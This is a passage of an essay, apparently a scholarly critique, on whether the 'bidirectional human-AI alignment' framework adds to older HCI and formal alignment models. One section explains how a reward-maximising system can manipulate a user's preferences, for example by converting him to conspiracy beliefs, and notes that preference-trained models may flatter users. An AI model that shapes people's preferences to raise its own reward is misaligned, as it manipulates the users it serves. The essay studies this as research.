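For their CHI 2026 workshop, Shen and colleagues planned a three-hour programme in which groups would connect ideas across disciplines and then draft short position pieces. This could start collaborations, but attendance is evidence only of interest. Better evidence of integration would be a later study by people who met there in which a model's training depended on an HCI result. Counting new co-authors could mislead, because people can write a survey together without using one another's findings. The framework paper alone has 24 authors, which makes 276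 pairs of collaborators.

Some later papers use the framework to describe their own subject. *Rationalize* (2026) is about visual analytics, the use of interactive displays to explore data. It uses the framework's two processes to discuss how people and AI systems make sense of data together, and concludes that bidirectional alignment is about "how reasoning is shared, surfaced, and revised". This is a reasonable view of data analysis, but it is much narrower than the framework, which also covers job losses and regulation. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025) applies the same term to schools. It calls for developers to make systems transparent and fair, and for people in education to have the knowledge and confidence to challenge them.

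People writing about quite different things evidently find the name useful, as Sartori would expect of a chapter heading. A citation count would be better evidence of integration if it separated HCI papers from machine-learning papers and recorded what each used the framework for. If nearly all the citations came from HCI, the framework would mainly be a way for HCI researchers to explain why their work matters to alignment.

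Two years after the framework appeared, other researchers were still calling for the fields to come together. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object to treating preferences as static, much as Shen and colleagues do. They want researchers to study how people's behaviour and a model's behaviour change together over repeated interactions, and say this will require combining machine learning with the social and decision sciences. They call their approach "interactive and complementary alignment", so a search of titles and abstracts for "bidirectional" would miss the paper.

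## Whether the framework renames older work on people and computers

In *HCC Is All You Need*, the HCI researcher Eric Gilbert (2024) argues in about one page that alignment is a type of human-centered computing (HCC), and so an old subject under a new name. He was writing about alignment in general and does not cite the bidirectional framework, so a critic who wants to use his argument against Shen and colleagues has to extend it.

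Gilbert first limits his subject to alignment in the common, broad sense that academics now use, which is the "sensible kind" in his subtitle. He writes that the word became prominent among people interested in cryptocurrency and artificial general intelligence, and he cites work that links it to eugenics. But that history would be weak evidence against the word's current use. Statisticians still use correlation, an idea they got from Francis Galton, who also coined the term "eugenics".

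The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Alignment, of the sensible kind, aims to make a complex technology do what people want.
2. HCC has the same aim, and its researchers have made progress towards it for over 40 years.
3. Alignment is therefore a type of HCC.
4. Alignment researchers should use HCC's theories, methods and findings instead of reinventing them, and perhaps nobody needs the word "alignment".

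To support the second step, Gilbert lists eight questions that HCC researchers study, all of which chatbot developers also face. The questions are who the users are, how to find out what they want, how stable their wants are, whether they can help with the design, what other designs are possible, whether a technology is good for people, what design cannot fix, and how to avoid building oppression into a system.

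The third step is weaker, because two fields can share an aim without one containing the other. Vaccine chemists and nurses both want to prevent disease, but vaccine chemistry isn't a branch of nursing. Gilbert acknowledges that alignment researchers soon turn to technical problems, such as how to learn a reward function that matches what users want. HCC researchers can say a lot about what the reward should reflect, but machine-learning researchers do most of the work on getting a model to follow it.

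### What Gilbert's formula leaves fixed

Gilbert also states his argument as a formula, joking that he is trying to observe academic norms:

{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ arg min over AI′ of ∫ L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

Here h is one thing that people want, and L is a loss function that measures how badly a system serves that want. For each system that developers could build (AI′), the integral adds up the losses over everything people want, and "arg min" picks the system with the lowest total. Researchers could score failures in different ways, so 𝓛 is a family of loss functions. The curly brackets collect every loss function together with a system that minimizes its total, and ⊂ means that this collection lies inside HCC.

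Suppose one person wants short answers from an assistant and another wants long ones. Assistant A suits the first person perfectly and the second badly, with losses of 0 and 6. Assistant B gives medium-length answers, with a loss of 4 for each person. A has the lower total loss, 6 against 8. But if researchers square the losses so that large failures count for more, B has the lower total, 32 against 36. HCC researchers can help decide whether to square the losses, since that depends on how much one person's disappointment should matter compared with another's.

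Gilbert's argument also leaves out the effect a system can have on what people want. In the formula, developers search over possible systems, but people's wants stay the same whichever system developers build. Shen and colleagues reject this static, one-way picture of alignment. If wants depended on the system, developers could lower the total by building one that persuades people to want what it already does.

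Gilbert's prose is better than his formula here, because one of his eight questions is about how stable people's wants are. He gives only one reference for that question, compared with seven each for who the users are and how to find out what they want. The question with the fewest references is the one that matters most to the framework, although his references are examples and not a survey of the field.

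Even if alignment belongs to human-centered computing (HCC), it may still deserve its own name. Gilbert says in a footnote that HCC contains HCI, and no one concludes that HCI researchers should give up the name HCI. To show that the framework only renames older work, a critic still has to find its claims in that work.

### Extending the argument to the framework

Gilbert's argument already covers the AI-side direction, which is about fitting a technology to people. The human-side direction is about helping people adjust to a technology, which the first step of his argument does not mention. To apply his argument here, a critic has to add that HCC also covers this adjustment and that HCC researchers had already made the framework's claims about it.

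Shen and colleagues more or less grant the first addition. In the 2024 version, they describe the human side as a perspective from HCI and social science, and offer it as guidance for HCI researchers and user-experience designers. They also filed the paper under a single category in the ACM's subject index, "HCI theory, concepts and models", which falls under human-centered computing (HCC). Authors choose such categories partly to reach suitable reviewers, but Shen and colleagues would find it hard to say that their framework lies outside HCC.

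In a figure caption in the 2024 version, Shen and colleagues called aligning humans to AI a "novel concept". They dropped the phrase from the corresponding caption in 2025, and the new abstract instead describes this direction as "critical" and "underexplored". "Underexplored" is a claim about how much research exists, and a topic can seem neglected if the search starts in 2019 and leaves out the decades when people studied it most.

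### Trust and reliance

Pilots and control-room operators relied on automation long before chatbots existed. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined what went wrong. In a 1997 article, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. "Disuse" was neglecting automation that could help, as when operators ignore an alarm because it has often been false. "Abuse" was when designers and managers automated a task without enough thought for the people who would work with the result.

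In their 2004 review "Trust in Automation", John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People are more likely to rely on a machine they trust, but other things also affect reliance, such as how busy they are. Lee and See described trust as well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They added that people may need to trust one function of a machine more than another.

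Suppose an AI assistant gets 90 per cent of dates right but only 40 per cent of legal citations. A lawyer who asks for equal numbers of each expects any given answer to have a 65 per cent chance of being right. Her estimate is correct on average, but she trusts the dates too little and the citations too much.

The 2025 framework paper recommends levels of trust and reliance that match an AI system's competence and reliability. This was Lee and See's main recommendation in their earlier paper, subtitled "Designing for Appropriate Reliance". HCI researchers had already taken much of this topic from human factors before the framework paper addressed it.

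The 2024 version was less clear than the older work. Shen and colleagues defined "AI Reliability" as how far people use and rely on AI with low error rates, and "Trustworthiness" as whether people decide to trust it. Both words normally describe a machine, but these definitions mostly describe its users. By the second definition, a fraudulent product that everyone trusted would be trustworthy. Lee and See's terms are better for research because researchers can use them to say that people rely on a system more than they should.

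The framework may add something to older work when people need to judge a system's values as well as its accuracy. Shen and colleagues found little research on how people can evaluate AI critically across a wide range of values. A reader could check every fact in a model's summary of a political debate and still not notice that it gives one side more space. Lee and See had already said that people base trust partly on a machine's purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do. But the designers of a general-purpose model have no specific purpose in mind for most requests, so a user can't look it up as a pilot could for an autopilot. Their concept still applies to such models, but researchers need new ways to measure whether people's trust is justified.

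### Understanding a system

By the early 1980s, psychologists were calling a person's beliefs about how a machine works a "mental model." Donald Norman noticed, for instance, that people pressed a calculator's clear key several times when once was enough, because they weren't sure what the calculator had stored.

Norman also described two gulfs between a person and a computer. As Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interactive AI Alignment*, the gulf of execution is the need to work out what input will achieve a goal, and the gulf of evaluation is the need to understand the system's current state. Someone who wants wider margins in a document has to find the right menu, then check that the page changed as she wanted.

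Both gulfs appear in "Direct Manipulation Interfaces", the 1985 article by Norman, Edwin Hutchins and James Hollan that *SPEAR* cites. They thought designers could narrow the gulfs by bringing a system's language closer to the user's, or users could narrow them by learning to think in the system's terms.

The best evidence I know of for the charge that the framework renames older work is a claim made 39 years before it, not just an earlier paper on the same topic. The claim is that a person and a machine can come to fit each other better if either one changes.

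Hutchins, Hollan and Norman mainly wanted users to get their work done. Shen and colleagues also want people to judge whether an AI system is behaving rationally and ethically, and a person can operate a system well without being able to do that. But HCC researchers had taken this step too. Gilbert cites a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum on bias in computer systems, and a book on value sensitive design, a method that accounts for the values of everyone a technology affects. In their CHI 2026 workshop proposal, Shen and colleagues list value-sensitive design among the keywords for their theme on values.

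HCC researchers had also studied what happens when people learn about an algorithm. In a 2015 paper that is also on Gilbert's list, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users what the site's algorithm had left out of their news feeds. More than half had not known that an algorithm was choosing the posts, and some had thought that friends were deliberately excluding them. In a follow-up months later, the researchers found that knowing about the algorithm had led participants to use the site more actively and feel more in control. The study is relevant to both of the framework's human-side questions, and it came out four years before the review's search period begins.

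### A third gulf

Terry and colleagues accept the old HCI concepts but think that AI has made them incomplete. Two of them, Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris, also co-wrote the framework paper.

In most software, the user chooses operations, such as deleting a word or drawing a line. With generative AI, she describes the outcome she wants and the system chooses the operations. She can ask for a to-do list app without knowing how to program. Terry and colleagues conclude that she then has to bridge three gulfs:

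| Gulf | What the user needs | Example for the to-do list app |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agreement with the system on what it will produce | The assistant says it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete tasks |
| Process | Some view of how the system works, and control over it | The assistant describes the code libraries and the coding style it will use |
| Validation | A way to check and understand the result | The user runs the code in an isolated test environment |

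The gulf of specification corresponds to Norman's gulf of execution, and the gulf of validation to his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf spans both of his, because seeing how a system reached a result can help a person control the system and check the result. Terry and colleagues need the extra gulf because the machine now does work that the user used to do, often in an unfamiliar way. Many image generators, for example, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so someone who dislikes the picture can't correct it by thinking about how she would have painted it.

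One solution is to let users work with a simpler version of the process. Terry and colleagues describe a system by Michael Liu and co-workers that writes code for spreadsheets, then translates it into steps in plain language. Users can edit the steps, and the system writes new code from them. People who tried it found that the steps helped them understand the code and find mistakes.

The process gulf is partly an old problem. Terry and colleagues point out that people who use SQL, a language for searching databases, have long described the records they want and left the software to find them. In 1989, Earl Wiener reported that pilots of highly automated airliners often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. AI has brought the problem to many more people and made it harder to solve, because even experts can't fully explain how a large neural network produces its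 answers.

Norman expected good design to bridge his gulfs, but Terry and colleagues argue that people may never be able to fully bridge any of the three new ones if AI becomes advanced enough. A very general system might be unable to show people everything it can do, and people might be unable to check work beyond their own abilities. This point is new, but it comes from thinking about the new systems and has little to do with bidirectional alignment.

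Terry and colleagues use "bidirectional" mostly to refer to telling users what a system can do. For example, a coding assistant might warn someone that it has not learned the programming language she asked for. They explain this in older HCI terms, as showing the user the system's affordances (what it allows her to do) and correcting her mental model. Their three-gulf model would be just as good without the word "bidirectional".

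### People and tools that change each other

Another goal of the framework is for AI and society to "co-evolve". HCI researchers had at least two accounts of this by the early 1990s. Wendy Mackay developed the idea of co-adaptation in her 1990 doctoral thesis at MIT, on software that users can customise. She argued that people learn to work with a program as they find it, but also change it to suit their own purposes. In one study, she followed 51 users of a Unix system for four months. Many made little use of the options for customising it, because doing so took time away from their work.

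John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described a slower process, the task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool for tasks people already do. Once people have it, they start doing different tasks, so designers need to build something else. For example, an accountant whose spreadsheet recalculates a budget in seconds may start trying out dozens of budgets, and then need a way to compare them.

Shen and colleagues don't claim to have invented co-evolution. The 2024 version quotes Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues, who wrote in 2000 that our use of technology changes how we think, which affects the technology we make next. The team probably also knew the HCI tradition, because Tiffany Knearem, who led its HCI group, wrote her doctorate under Carroll.

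A supporter of the framework can reply that AI systems learn from their users, which earlier tools rarely did. Mackay describes users deciding to change the software, and Carroll and Rosson describe designers doing so. But a video recommender can update itself from what people watch, without anyone choosing the particular change. An office worker who writes a rule to sort her email can delete it later, while a viewer may not know that she has changed a recommender and would have trouble finding out which clicks did it.

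I think this difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Some older systems did adapt. Terry and colleagues mention Eric Horvitz's LookOut, from 1999, which inferred what users wanted from the context. And when a company collects conversations with its chatbot, trains a new version and releases it months later, it is following something close to Carroll and Rosson's cycle. The older accounts fit less well when a system updates continually from behaviour it is also influencing, but alignment researchers already had formal models of that situation before the framework appeared.

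What people want can also change while they use a system that stays the same. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues' term for how people's standards shift as they look at a model's outputs. Someone grading summaries might realise only at the tenth that she cares about length.

Gilbert cites only one work on the stability of people's wants, a 1987 book by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and it contains a broader version of criteria drift. Suchman argued that people work out what to do as they go along, and that a plan is only one of the things they use. She watched pairs of novices try to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system guessed their plans from the few actions it could detect, so it often misunderstood them. Criteria drift is more useful to developers than Suchman's broader idea because it implies that they shouldn't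 finish writing their tests before anyone has seen what the model produces.

### One paper under two headings

Gilbert and the researchers who proposed the framework both claim "Sensible AI", a 2022 paper by Harmanpreet Kaur, Eytan Adar, Gilbert and Cliff Lampe. "Sensible AI" argues that researchers who try to make AI understandable concentrate on the explanation and neglect the person who receives it. It draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who thought that people's identities and social surroundings affect how they make sense of events. A nurse and a hospital manager might therefore need different explanations of the same prediction.

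Gilbert cites the paper by Kaur and her co-authors as an example of HCC, under the question of who the users are. Shen and colleagues list it under "Align Humans with AI", among studies of how people make sense of AI. Kaur and her co-authors did the work two years before the framework appeared, and the new heading adds nothing to what they found. Gilbert also cites an early version of Terry and colleagues' paper, as research on what people want, and the 2024 framework paper takes its definition of alignment from the same version.

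Still, this is not a clear case of the jangle fallacy, because Shen and colleagues don't claim that the two headings name different things. They also thank all three of Kaur's co-authors, Gilbert, Adar and Lampe, for comments or advice, so they seem to have known whose work they were classifying.

The new name could mislead readers. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes the idea that people and AI should adjust to each other as an HCI view, calls it "bidirectional alignment", and puts work on trust and mental models under that name. A student who looked up the term would find a review of mostly recent papers, and might never reach Lee and See or Norman. She could then repeat research that has already been done, such as showing that people ignore alarms that are often false.

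Shen and colleagues do not appear to have answered Gilbert's charge in print. No detailed criticism from 2025 or 2026 applying the charge to their framework has been found either, though a wider search might find one. Shen and colleagues came closest to answering it in their 2025 NeurIPS tutorial, where they told machine-learning researchers that alignment is not just about AI and that "Humans Matter". HCI researchers would not need to hear this, but some machine-learning researchers might. If the new name is meant for people who don't read HCI, it could be useful even if everything it covers is old, provided that those people go on to use the older findings.

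### What HCI can offer

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people interpret data, doubts that they will. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, she took a position between Gilbert's and that of researchers who see no need for HCI. She thinks HCI can help a lot with alignment, but not in the way most machine-learning researchers want.

Hullman compares the HCI researcher to a consulting statistician. A client may ask for a technique for extracting an answer from a messy dataset, but the statistician is often most useful when explaining that the client needs to collect different data. Similarly, machine-learning researchers might ask for help with the screens on which people compare a model's answers. She thinks they could often manage this without HCI, or would learn more from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive and judge stimuli. Researchers in that field know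 about problems such as lapses of attention and the effects of earlier comparisons on later ones.

Hullman says HCI researchers bring a serious effort to understand the people they design for, and the conviction that those people don't all have the same values. Taking both seriously could mean rethinking a model from the beginning. She sees little incentive for machine-learning researchers to do that, because collaborating with HCI researchers is slow and their own field moves fast. She therefore thinks it is up to HCI researchers to learn machine learning well enough to make concrete suggestions, and to publish them where machine-learning researchers will read them.

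Her position fits the history better than Gilbert's. She remembers that, before "alignment" became a fashionable word, HCI researchers were annoyed when Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline". HCI researchers have evidently complained about reinvention for years without persuading many people in machine learning to read their work.

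An example from the NeurIPS tutorial shows that her advice can work. Mitchell Gordon presented "jury learning", a method he and his colleagues had published at CHI in 2022. Developers of a filter for toxic comments usually ask several people to label each comment and train the filter on the majority's answers. With jury learning, they instead decide how many jurors should come from each group of labellers, and a model predicts how each juror would vote. When participants in a study chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the filter's decisions changed.

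That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, though not that the new decisions were better. Two years before the framework existed, the researchers took a typical HCI question, whose judgement should count, and turned it into something developers can train. Gordon's tutorial presented an HCI paper as alignment research, which is another case of relabelling, but it also brought a usable method to a machine-learning audience.

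Other HCI methods may be harder to transfer. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) credits HCI researchers with understanding that people form their intentions while they interact with a system. These researchers have designed previews of possible results, side-by-side comparisons, and prompts that slow people down before they act. But the paper argues that these methods are tied to particular domains and that no one has yet extended them to general-purpose models. A photo editor's designer can choose suitable previews because she knows roughly what users will do, whereas a chatbot's designer can't know whether the next request will be about a poem or a tax return.

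When a reader asked how to make people check AI outputs properly, Hullman described several tools she had recently seen that show different answers to the same prompt, so that users can see how much the answers vary. She pointed out that this won't help much if all the answers contain the same falsehood. Parasuraman and Riley would have recognised the danger as misuse, but a designer could not learn from their article what to do when one model repeats the same mistake in every answer.

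Another reader objected that alignment research is broader than HCI. He described a powerful AI system with its own goal that can manipulate people to achieve it, and he doubted that a better interface would help. Hullman asked whether anything could be broader than HCI, which now includes much of the humanities. But she also said she didn't expect HCI to solve many of the specific problems that machine-learning researchers call alignment.

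The breadth of HCI that she jokes about is also a problem for Gilbert. Sartori's test, which asks what a concept excludes, applies to "human-centered computing" (HCC) as much as to "alignment". If HCC includes everything about people and technology, then it includes alignment, but also almost any other research on AI that affects someone. An alignment researcher could agree with Gilbert and still not know which HCC findings to read first.

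## Two-way models that alignment research already had

Shen and colleagues justify their framework partly by claiming that researchers have traditionally treated alignment as static and one-way. These are separate faults, since alignment could be two-way but static if a person and a machine taught each other for years while the person's values never changed. A company that retrained a chatbot every week on fresh ratings, without helping anyone understand it, would be doing one-way alignment that isn't static.

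Before the framework appeared in June 2024, alignment and robotics researchers had built at least four formal models that avoid one of these faults.

### Assistance games

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a number that its designers define. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes a person's behavior and infers what reward she seems to be pursuing.

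Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. First, a robot that copied a person's reward would want coffee for itself in the morning, but designers can fix that by having the robot maximise her reward instead. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes she does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were learning from her. She would teach the robot more by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it try, even if the first cups are undrinkable, than by making her usual cup in silence.

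They therefore defined alignment as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- S, the states the world can be in
- A_human and A_robot, the actions open to each player
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of things the human might want, one of which (θ) is what she does want
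- R, the reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, their actions and θ
- P₀, the probability of each starting state and each θ
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

Only the human sees θ. The human and the robot then act, observe each other, and receive the same reward. Nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both get more reward if the robot finds out what the human wants.

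In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot doesn't know θ and starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to ignore it can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

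The same sums for any θ give her total reward:

| What she makes | What the robot then makes | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92 × (1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 × θ |

Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), the limits that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

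At 0.49, she has a preference, but she teaches the robot best by acting as if she had none. This matters for anyone who trains a model on people's choices. If a user marks down a good answer to teach the chatbot to be briefer, developers who read the rating as a report of the answer's quality will misunderstand it.

The example proves that people can have a reason to teach, but the gain is tiny. Averaged over every value of θ, teaching raises her total from 69 to about 69.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found more general support in simulations where a robot watched a demonstration to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from the teacher. But an algorithm played the human,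 so the simulations are evidence about good teaching, not about how people behave.

A designer also has to decide whether the robot should expect people to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatches. In one, the person is teaching, but the robot interprets her actions as if she were just doing the task. In the other, the person is just doing the task, but the robot interprets her actions as teaching. The paper proves that the team does better with the first mismatch in any game where the players share a payoff. A designer who is unsure whether her users are teaching should therefore be cautious about assuming that they are.

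Assistance games are two-way because each player adjusts to the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that their mathematics could help train people to be better teachers, which would belong to the framework's human side. But the games are static, because θ never changes. The human also knows θ from the start, unlike someone who discovers at the tenth summary that she cares about length.

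### Robots that persuade and give way

Roboticists have modelled people who change their minds. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) considers a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door, because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person may not know this and may want the robot to face the other way. HCI researchers had already described co-adaptation in words, and this study modelled one kind of it mathematically. When the two follow different plans, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability α and keeps her own with probability 1 − α. The robot starts without a known value for α and estimates it from how she responds.

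In a related experiment from *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each person said which bottle she wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice by giving it a value of 11 in the robot's calculations and hers a value of 10. They subtracted 0.32 for each step in which the robot was plainly heading for a different bottle from hers.

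The robot could therefore afford about three steps of disagreement. Someone with an α of 0.75 gives way after 1.3 steps on average, so the robot should insist. Someone with an α of 0.25 takes four steps, which cost more than the better bottle gains, so it should do as she wants. (This is a rough calculation that ignores how far the arm has to travel.)

The researchers compared this adaptive robot with an obedient one, which followed people's preferences, and a fixed one, which always went for the better bottle. Everyone did the task three times. With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last attempt. Only 2 of the 17 people with the obedient robot changed bottles.

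People trusted the adaptive robot more than the fixed one, giving it an average of 3.94 out of 5. Trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly, but with groups this small the study could easily have missed a difference. The researchers warned the adaptive and obedient groups that "the robot has a mind of its own", but they don't report warning the fixed group. People in that group may have trusted their robot less partly because it surprised them by ignoring them, which would be consistent with Kocielnik's work on preparing users for an imperfect assistant.

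In the table-carrying study's online experiment with 69 people, participants were more likely to switch plans with the adaptive robot than with one that had learned their preferences. The researchers predicted that stubborn people would come to trust the adaptive robot more over time, but an experiment with 43 people did not support this. In another experiment, with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt while carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when passing a robot in a corridor. This suggests that α measures something about the person as well as the task.

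The bottle experiment assumes that the robot knows which bottle is better. If the robot were wrong, the same method would lead the most adaptable people into the mistake. α measures how readily someone gives way, but it doesn't distinguish a person who has understood the robot's reasons from one who is tired of arguing. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) goes further, with a model in which a robot can fail on purpose to teach a person something. This is close to what the framework's early phrase "Aligning Humans to AI" seemed to describe. Under the 2025 definition, people should think critically about AI, but these models have no variable for critical thinking.

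### An experiment with the same name

The term "bidirectional value alignment" is two years older than the framework. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used it for a game in which a human commander sent three robot scouts across an unknown map. The scouts had to reach the far corner, but they could also save time, investigate bombs, explore or collect gold. The researchers gave each commander percentages for how much these four goals mattered, and the scouts had to work them out from which of their proposed routes the commander accepted or rejected.

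Yuan and colleagues had the opposite complaint to Shen and colleagues. They were writing about explainable AI, in which a system gives reasons for its decisions, and they objected that in most of this work only the human's understanding changes while the machine stays fixed. They measured alignment in both directions:

- how well the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities matched her real ones
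- how well the commander's idea of that estimate matched what the scouts had actually inferred

The study had 135 participants, randomly assigned to three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a short reason for each route, such as that it was among the fastest. The third saw all of this, along with each route's drawbacks and how the scouts' priorities were changing.

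The researchers scored each match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 on average when they are unrelated. At the end of the game, the scouts scored about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

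The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so the explanations must have helped by changing the feedback that people gave. People can correct a machine better when they can see what it has misunderstood. The result is good evidence for one of the framework's central ideas, that work on one direction can help the other.

However, while commanders who read the full explanations understood the scouts better than those who read the short ones, the scouts did not learn significantly more from them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have overloaded the commanders. Another possibility is that the commanders had no way to use what they had learned, since they could only accept or reject each of three routes, which allowed eight possible replies per round.

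Explanations also made no significant difference to how much people trusted the scouts. The scouts always reached their destination in the end, so people may have had little reason to distrust them. The study didn't establish whether better alignment led to better results in the game, and the researchers left that question for later work.

Like an assistance game, the experiment is two-way but static. The researchers set the commanders' priorities, which stayed the same throughout, so the scouts could not have persuaded a commander to value gold more.

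### Preferences that a system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption that preferences stay fixed. In their model, θ stands for a person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Both the world and θ can change at each step, with probabilities that depend on what the AI system does:

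T(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

The system can therefore earn more reward either by doing what someone wants or by changing what they want. In the main example, Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, his original preferences return.

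Whether the system should show Bob conspiracy theories depends on which Bob does the rating. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him one at each of five steps gives these totals:

| Whose ratings count | A similar existing method | Total over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time | −100 + (4 × 100) = 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | Standard training of language models on human preferences | 5 × 100 = 500 |
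| Bob as he was at the start | Long training against a reward model fitted once | 5 × (−100) = −500 |

Under the first two objectives, a system that maximises its reward will convert Bob. It will do so even if nobody rewards manipulation itself, because changing Bob is the easiest way to get high ratings. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a class of cases in which a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If she gives higher ratings on average in the long run after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead and counts her ratings as she gives them will change her.

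The comparison with language models is looser than the one with recommenders. People choose between two answers after reading them, so they may choose one because it flatters them or hides something. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why models trained on these choices sometimes tell people what they want to hear.

Relying on Bob's original preferences, which looks safer, works only if developers record them before he changes. If they fit the reward model to Bob after his conversion, the system will keep him a believer and will convert him again if he loses interest. Serving someone's original preferences can also lead him to a life he hates. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

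Making the system shortsighted doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait, even though people come to distrust it. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in every one. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if doing so leaves no version of the person worse off than doing nothing would. In Bob's case, no action passes that test, so the system does nothing.

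The mathematics can't be used to determine which influence is acceptable. The same numbers could describe a pupil who hates violin practice until a teacher gets her to enjoy it, and many people would approve of that. The framework's 2025 definition is meant to address this by saying that AI should support human agency. That aim is reasonable, but developers would still need a way to tell whether a particular change in someone's preferences supports or undermines their agency.

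### How far the premise holds

The models leave out much of what the framework includes, though not always the same things:

| Model | People's critical judgement | Institutions and society |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | The human knows what she wants and only has to convey it | One human and one robot |
| Mutual adaptation | She can resist the robot, but the model doesn't record why | One human and one robot |
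| The scout game | She can spot what the scouts have misunderstood and reject their plans | One commander and a team of scouts |
| Changeable preferences | The system can alter the judgement she would use to criticise it | Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to a group's shared values |

None of these models covers a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, a regulator banning one, or a profession changing its training because of AI. The scout game comes closest to covering critical judgement, but the commander can't question whether she should use scouts at all. If the framework adds anything to alignment research, the addition is more likely to concern these questions than the general idea that people and AI affect each other.

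It is wrong to describe the whole field of alignment research as one-way. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered their two-way game as a formal definition of the alignment problem. Ouyang and colleagues published the training method that Shen and colleagues cite as one-way six years later. Inverse reinforcement learning is older than both and is one-way, but alignment researchers had already criticised it for that reason.

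The criticism that alignment research is "static" is fairer. Assistance games and the scout game both keep people's values fixed, and Carroll and colleagues start from the same complaint as the framework, writing that existing techniques use "a single, static reward function" to represent human preferences. The premise therefore describes well how developers usually train language models on preferences, where a person's choice between two answers becomes a fixed piece of data. Shen and colleagues' claim would be easier to defend if they limited it to that kind of training.

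Researchers have continued to develop these two-way models. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, describes the 2016 game as a common way to model value alignment. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews research in which people and machines learn from each other, in settings from factories to language lessons. It includes the bounded-memory model behind the table-carrying robot. In that model, people respond only to the last few steps of an interaction.

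*AssistanceZero* (2025) tries to bring assistance games closer to everyday AI. It argues that training on human ratings discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because raters judge single answers and a clarifying question does little to answer the request. It tests assistance games in a version of the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant that doesn't know the design helps someone put up a building. In the longer term, it proposes replacing the usual preference training for language models with assistance games.

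*AssistanceZero* also gives a practical reason why two-way models have been hard to adopt. To train an assistant this way, developers need a model that predicts how people will respond to whatever the assistant does, which ordinary preference training doesn't require, and learning algorithms that can handle a much harder problem. Developers could agree with everything Shen and colleagues say about two-way alignment and still lack both. HCI researchers may be able to help with the predictive model, because they have spent decades observing how people respond to computers.

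## Whether the wider meaning hides the problem of AI motives

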